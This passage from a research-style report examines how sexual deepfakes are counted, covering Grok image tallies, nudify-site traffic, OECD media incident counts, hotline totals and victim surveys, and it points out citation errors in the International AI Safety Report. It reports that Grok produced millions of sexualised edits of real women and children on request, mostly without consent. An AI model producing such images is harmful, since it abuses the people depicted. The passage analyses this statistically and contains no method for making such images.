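The totals differ by two million, while the sampling error is about 30,000. Some of the difference comes from the dates, since the mix of requests changed from day to day, and some from the classification software. But the definition also has a large effect, even within one dataset. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, so counting only women lowers the share from 53% to about 43%. That is close to the New York Times figure, and the change is about 15 times the sampling error. The sampling error formula also doesn't account for misclassified images. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, which can confirm a share of 53% only to within about ten points.

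None of the four counts measures sexual deepfakes in the strict sense. Most of them include images of people in bikinis, and nobody has published a total that leaves out swimwear. Consent is also uncertain, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Most probably had not, since Bouchaud found that when people called on Grok in a reply, they were replying to another user's post 97.5% of the time, although that figure covers requests of every kind.

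Conger and colleagues compare the 1.8 million Grok images they counted with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepfakes at its peak. Grok's output was enormous, but it consisted of still images made over nine days, many of them of women in swimwear, while the MrDeepfakes videos were explicit and had built up over years. The count also leaves out anything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

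The number of requests is a poor measure of how many images are made. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance and found 428,000 in five months, far fewer than the sexualised images Grok made in nine days. Requests can also overstate output. The Institute found over 33,000 in February, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped complying. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) counted 24,105 items of nudified content on one 4chan board in 41 days and found that only 22.6% of requests received an answer.

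### News reports and hotlines

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a graph showing a steep rise in incidents involving AI-generated content since 2021. The data come from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which finds incidents in the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news-tracking service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups together those about the same event.

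The graph therefore shows how many separate stories journalists wrote about. It covers every kind of generated content, including voice-clone scams, so the sexual part could have grown faster or more slowly than the total. The method has also changed, and the OECD's *Event Registry data* gives a separate description for incidents before November 2024. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* describes the data as media reports and uses them to follow shifts in attention.

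News coverage can change much faster than the amount of abuse. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that news items about synthetic intimate imagery rose from 3,307 in December 2025 to 18,510 in January 2026, largely because of Grok. The monitor also logged the institute's own report on nudify traffic as an AI incident, so a study of existing websites added one to the count, just as a school case with 60 victims might.

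Hotlines count material that analysts have examined, so their totals are more reliable but cover less. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, recorded 8,029 AI-made items in 2025. Some of these may show invented children rather than deepfakes of real ones. The total also depends on where analysts search and what the public reports to them.

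Medeiros and colleagues write that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received over 30,000 reports in 2025 of people *trying* to generate such material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of 23,300 Grok images of children in 11 days is almost three times the British total for a year, but it includes images of children in swimwear, many of which would not meet a hotline's criteria.

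Report Remove, a British service, lets children report nude images of themselves. Nearly one in five of its confirmed reports involve altered or AI-made pictures, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *CSA partners from around the world join forces*. These reports come from children who knew about an image and asked for help, so the figure can't be applied to children in general.

### From visits to victims

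To turn traffic into a number of people depicted, a researcher would need something like this:

people depicted = visits × images per visit × fraction showing a real person without consent ÷ images per person

Only the first term, the number of visits, has an estimate. If one visit in 50 produces an image, half of the images show a real person who didn't consent, and each of these people appears in 20 images, then the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites correspond to about 80,000 people. If every visit produces one image, 90% of the images are non-consensual, and each person appears in two, the total is 72 million people, or 900 times as many. These inputs are invented, but no study of nudify sites rules out either set.

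Estimating the number of victims from downloads requires a similar chain of assumptions with even less information, because nobody can observe what a model produces on a private computer. Counting images directly, as with Grok, removes only the first unknown. The 1.8 million images in the New York Times estimate could show 1.8 million women once each or 18,000 women a hundred times each. The average of eleven videos per person on MrDeepfakes doesn't resolve this, because it mostly describes celebrities with devoted fans, and a man who nudifies a photo of his co-worker may make only one image.

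## Surveys of people who were depicted and people who saw the images

Surveys avoid most of these assumptions because researchers ask people directly what has happened to them, and surveys also cover private individuals. But very few respondents report being victims, so even a low rate of wrong answers can change the result a lot.

### The ten-country survey

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), by Umbach, Henry and colleagues, reports the survey that the Safety Report's 2.2% figure comes from. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for the researchers in May and June 2023, with at least 1,600 in each of ten countries.

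The survey dealt with image-based sexual abuse in general, and only some respondents reached the question about deepfakes. To count as a victim, a person had to report three things in turn:

1. Since they turned 18, someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered intimate image of them without permission.
2. The image was a video.
3. The video was a deepfake.

The count excluded people who answered "don't know" at the last step. The second step probably matters more now, because it excludes nudified photos. A woman who found out that a male co-worker had run her photo through a nudify service would have been excluded at that step. The first step excludes anything that happened at school.

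| What respondents reported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone created a deepfake of them | 1.2% | 0.9 to 1.5% |
| Someone posted or sent one | 1.3% | 1.0 to 1.6% |
| Someone threatened to post or send one | 1.2% | 0.9 to 1.5% |
| Any of these | 2.2% | 1.8 to 2.6% |

The first three rows add up to 3.7%, so the average victim reported 1.7 of the three experiences.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated such images of them. The survey's figure for creation is 1.2%, and the 2.2% also includes anyone who had only received a threat. Slightly more people reported sharing than creation. Since a deepfake must be created before it can be shared, some respondents must have reported only the sharing. Between 1.3% and 2.2% reported creation, sharing or both, and so said that a deepfake of them existed. The total reaches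 2.2% only if no one had received only a threat.

The results varied widely by country:

| Country | Reported any victimisation |
|---|---|
| Australia | 3.7% |
| South Korea | 3.1% |
| Mexico | 2.9% |
| United States | 2.3% |
| France | 1.6% |
| Spain | 1.4% |
| Denmark | 1.0% |
| Netherlands | 1.0% |
| Poland | 0.9% |
| Belgium | 0.7% |

The overall 2.2% is weighted by population, so the 1,780 Americans have the most influence on it. The unweighted average of the ten countries is 1.9%. South Korea's figure is less reliable than the others. Umbach and colleagues suspect that the people who agreed to answer there were not typical of the population, because 15% described themselves as bisexual, compared with 3% to 7% elsewhere.

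### The UK survey and the 15% figure

The Safety Report's figure for exposure comes from Sippy and colleagues, who surveyed 1,403 UK adults between 31 May and 5 June 2024. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked whether they had personally encountered each of six types of deepfake. Of those surveyed, 18.8% said they had encountered deepfake pornography.

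The Safety Report gives 15%. In the paper's abstract, that number is an average over three kinds of harmful deepfake: pornography (18.8%), other potentially harmful deepfakes such as health misinformation (15.8%), and scams that imitate someone the respondent knows (9.0%).

(18.8 + 15.8 + 9.0) ÷ 3 = 14.5

This average doesn't describe any group of people. It is too low to be the share who had seen at least one harmful deepfake, which must be at least 18.8%. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the margin on 18.8% is about two points. No later version of the paper appears to change the figures. The mistake has already appeared in the news, where the Christian Institute's headline *One in six UK adults report seeing deepfake porn* is based on the 15%.

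The 18.8% figure also has limitations. Prolific's users spend time online, and 56% of this sample had degree-level qualifications, well above the share among UK adults. The question did not specify a time period, so someone who saw a single picture years ago counts the same as a regular viewer. Some people will also have seen a sexual deepfake without realising it, as only 17.4% of respondents felt confident they could spot a deepfake.

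### When a small error meets a rare event

Some people answer yes when surveys ask about things that never happened. Sippy and colleagues checked for this by asking about political deepfakes that had circulated and about five they had invented, such as a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. On average, 9.1% said they had seen the real ones and 3.5% said they had seen the invented ones. If false memories were equally common for both, more than a third of the reported sightings of real deepfakes were false.

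Errors like this matter far more when the real event is rare. In general,

observed rate = true rate × detection + (1 − true rate) × false-yes rate

Here, detection is the share of real victims who know what happened and say so. The false-yes rate is the share of everyone else who wrongly answer yes. Suppose that 1.2% of people are victims, that all of them say so, and that 1% of the others give a false yes:

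0.012 × 1 + 0.988 × 0.01 = 0.022

If 1.2% of people were victims and 1% of the rest wrongly said they were, a survey would find a rate of 2.2%, nearly double the true one. Among 10,000 respondents, 219 would report being victims, of whom 120 would be real victims and 99 would not. The same error rate has little effect on estimates of a common experience. If 18.8% of respondents reported exposure, the true figure would be 18.0%.

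Hidden victims push the other way. All of these combinations produce an observed rate of 2.2%:

| True rate | Detection | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 100% | 1% |
| 2.2% | 100% | 0% |
| 2.4% | 50% | 1% |
| 4.4% | 50% | 0% |
| 13.3% | 10% | 1% |

The 95% interval of 1.8% to 2.6% covers none of this, because it allows only for the luck of who was in the sample.

The false-yes rate in the ten-country survey was probably well below 3.5%. It is easier to misremember a headline about a politician than a sexual video of yourself. To give a false yes, a careless respondent also had to give three particular answers in a row, and YouGov removed bots and people who rushed. The results by country also suggest a low rate. If 1% of non-victims in every country had given a false yes, almost none of the reported victims in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands or Poland would be real. But careless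 answers may have been more common in some countries than others.

It is harder to estimate how many victims find out that they were depicted. Umbach and colleagues point out that people who make deepfakes for their own sexual gratification, or to practise their technical skills, have no reason to tell the person depicted. Some victims who do know will not want to say so in a survey. Respondents added 1,296 usable comments about deepfakes. If the commenters were typical of all respondents, about 28 of these comments came from people who had reported a personal experience, but none of the comments mentioned one.

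The true rate of deepfake *video* victimisation is below 2.2% only if the respondents who wrongly answered yes outnumber the victims who didn't know or didn't say.

### What a different question does

A 2019 survey found a rate more than six times as high. Asher Flynn and colleagues questioned 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, and 14.1% reported abuse involving deepfakes or digitally altered images, according to the summary by Sippy and colleagues. The figures were 11.3% for creation alone, 10.4% for distribution and 10.1% for threats.

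The technology was much worse in 2019 than in 2023, so this can't mean that sexual deepfakes became rarer. Flynn and colleagues counted both photos and videos, whether they were altered with AI or with ordinary editing software. Their sample also left out people over 64, who are probably less likely to report such abuse.

Other differences between the samples, if any, don't seem to be the main reason for the gap. In *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, Powell, Scott and colleagues report that 37.7% of respondents to a survey of the same size in the same three countries had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse since the age of 16. *Traces of Abuse* gives the corresponding figure from Umbach's survey of about 16,000 people as 22.6%. The overall rates differ by a factor of 1.7, but the rates for fakes differ by a factor of 6.4. Most of the extra difference probably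 comes from what each survey counted as a fake.

Neither figure is quite what a policymaker would want today, because the 14.1% includes many cases that didn't involve AI, and the 2.2% leaves out nudified photos, which may now be the most common kind of sexual deepfake.

### Why men report more victimisation than women

In counts of websites, almost everyone depicted is a woman, and nudify services mostly advertise pictures of women. But in surveys, men report more victimisation than women do. Umbach and colleagues found this for all three experiences, although the difference in sharing could be due to chance.

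| Reported experience | Men | Women | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone created a deepfake of them | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.2 (1.4 to 3.6) |
| Someone threatened to share one | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.9 (1.2 to 3.1) |
| Someone shared one | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.5) |

(The paper's text gives a ratio of 2.6 for men who received threats, but its table gives that ratio for men who *made* threats.) Flynn and colleagues also found higher rates among men in 2019.

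One possible explanation is sexual extortion, in which a criminal threatens to release an intimate image unless the victim pays. Umbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which men reported sexual extortion more often than heterosexual women did. The images may never be posted online, in which case web counts would miss them. The table fits this explanation fairly well because the gap is larger for creation and threats than for sharing, but the intervals overlap too much to confirm it.

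They also suggest that actresses and musicians, who rarely answer surveys, dominate web counts. This helps explain why the websites show so few men, but not why ordinary men would report more abuse than ordinary women.

Differences in awareness could explain some of the gap. The survey counted respondents as victims only if they identified the video as a deepfake, and 33% of men were at least a little familiar with deepfake pornography, compared with 23% of women. Women may also be less likely to find out about deepfakes of themselves if men mostly make them for private use. The survey also counted only videos, so it left out nudified photos, which are mostly of women.

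Finally, men may give more false yeses than women. If 0.6% of each sex were real victims, a false-yes rate of 1% among men and 0.1% among women would reproduce the figures for creation almost exactly. Researchers could check this by asking about an invented experience and comparing how often men and women claim it.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations, and the survey did not ask victims of deepfakes about the perpetrator's motives. The results therefore don't show that men are the main victims, but they do suggest that web counts miss some male victims. In the UK survey by Sippy and colleagues, women were far more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography, which is consistent with the pattern on the websites.

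### People who make, share or watch the images

Umbach and other colleagues have since surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US about their own behaviour. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. The rate was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US.

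In the ten-country survey, 1.8% had admitted to this, but the increase to 3.2% is not good evidence of growth, because the new survey asked about photos as well as videos, used a different company's panel and covered fewer countries. The best comparison is within the US, where the rate was 2.6% both times, despite the broader question. Australia's rate rose from 2.4% to 3.5%.

Among people who had shared sexual deepfakes, 56% said they had shared images of men and 41% images of women. This agrees with what men report as victims and comes from different respondents. It is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because people who falsely claim to be victims in one survey may resemble those who falsely claim to be perpetrators in another. A further 0.3% of all respondents said they had threatened to share altered images that did not exist, so some people who truthfully report a threat were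 never depicted.

Estimates of viewing depend heavily on the question:

- **Deliberate viewing, 2023.** In the ten-country survey, 6.2% had watched deepfake pornography of celebrities and 2.9% had watched it of ordinary people. Umbach and colleagues put this question only to the 28% who already knew something about the subject and treated everyone else as not having watched.
- **Deliberate viewing, newer survey.** Hedrih gives 18%, including 29% of men and 8% of women. This survey included photos.
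- **Any encounter, 2024.** The 18.8% from the UK survey includes people who came across an image by accident.

In a 2025 survey commissioned by the police, the consultancy Crest Advisory questioned a representative sample of 1,700 people in England and Wales. According to *New research highlights public attitudes towards non-consensual sexual deepfakes*, 21% had viewed a sexual deepfake of someone they didn't know, and 14% had viewed one of someone they did. The announcement lists these figures directly after the 67% who had seen, or might have seen, any deepfake, so it isn't clear whether they are percentages of that group or of everyone. If they are percentages of that group, they amount to 14% and 9% of the whole sample. Many people can see the same picture of one acquaintance, so even a share as high as 9% could reflect a much smaller number of people depicted.

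RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* reports that the newer Umbach survey team also plans to measure victimisation. The team does not appear to have published a result yet.

### Young people and schools

Surveys of adults provide little information about children, and many figures about children measure something other than victimisation. In the first Safety Report, Bengio cites a British survey in which 50% of children aged 8 to 15 had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. This figure covers deepfakes of every kind, including jokes and scams.

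A more relevant survey, *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* by Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), questioned 1,894 adolescents in Australia aged 16 to 18. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a page on an Australian politician's website, summarises the results. At least one in 25 respondents either had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had.

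The summary equates this to at least one young person in every Year 12 classroom, but that person may be a victim's friend rather than a victim. If each victim has three close friends who know, and no two victims share a friend, then one in 25 corresponds to one victim in 100. The "one in four" in the title is a share of cases of image-based child sexual abuse, not of children.

The difference between "it happened to me" and "I know of a case" is even larger when the question is about a whole school. Suppose that a boy in a school of 500 pupils makes a fake nude of one classmate, and 300 pupils hear about it. A survey of the whole school would find:

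- It happened to me: 1 ÷ 500 = 0.2%
- I know of a case: 300 ÷ 500 = 60%

If he had made images of 20 classmates instead, the victimisation rate would be 4%, but the share who know of a case could still be 60%, because the second question mostly measures how widely news of a case spreads.

Polls of teachers have the same limitation. Around one in ten of 4,300 secondary school teachers in England knew of pupils making "deepfake, sexually explicit videos" in the previous academic year, according to The Christian Institute, citing a poll for the Guardian. This could mean that a tenth of schools had a case and every teacher there heard about it, or that half of schools had one and a fifth of their teachers heard. If each school had 500 pupils and each case had one victim, 0.02% of pupils would have been depicted in the first situation and 0.1% in the second. With 20 victims per case, both shares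 would be 20 times higher.
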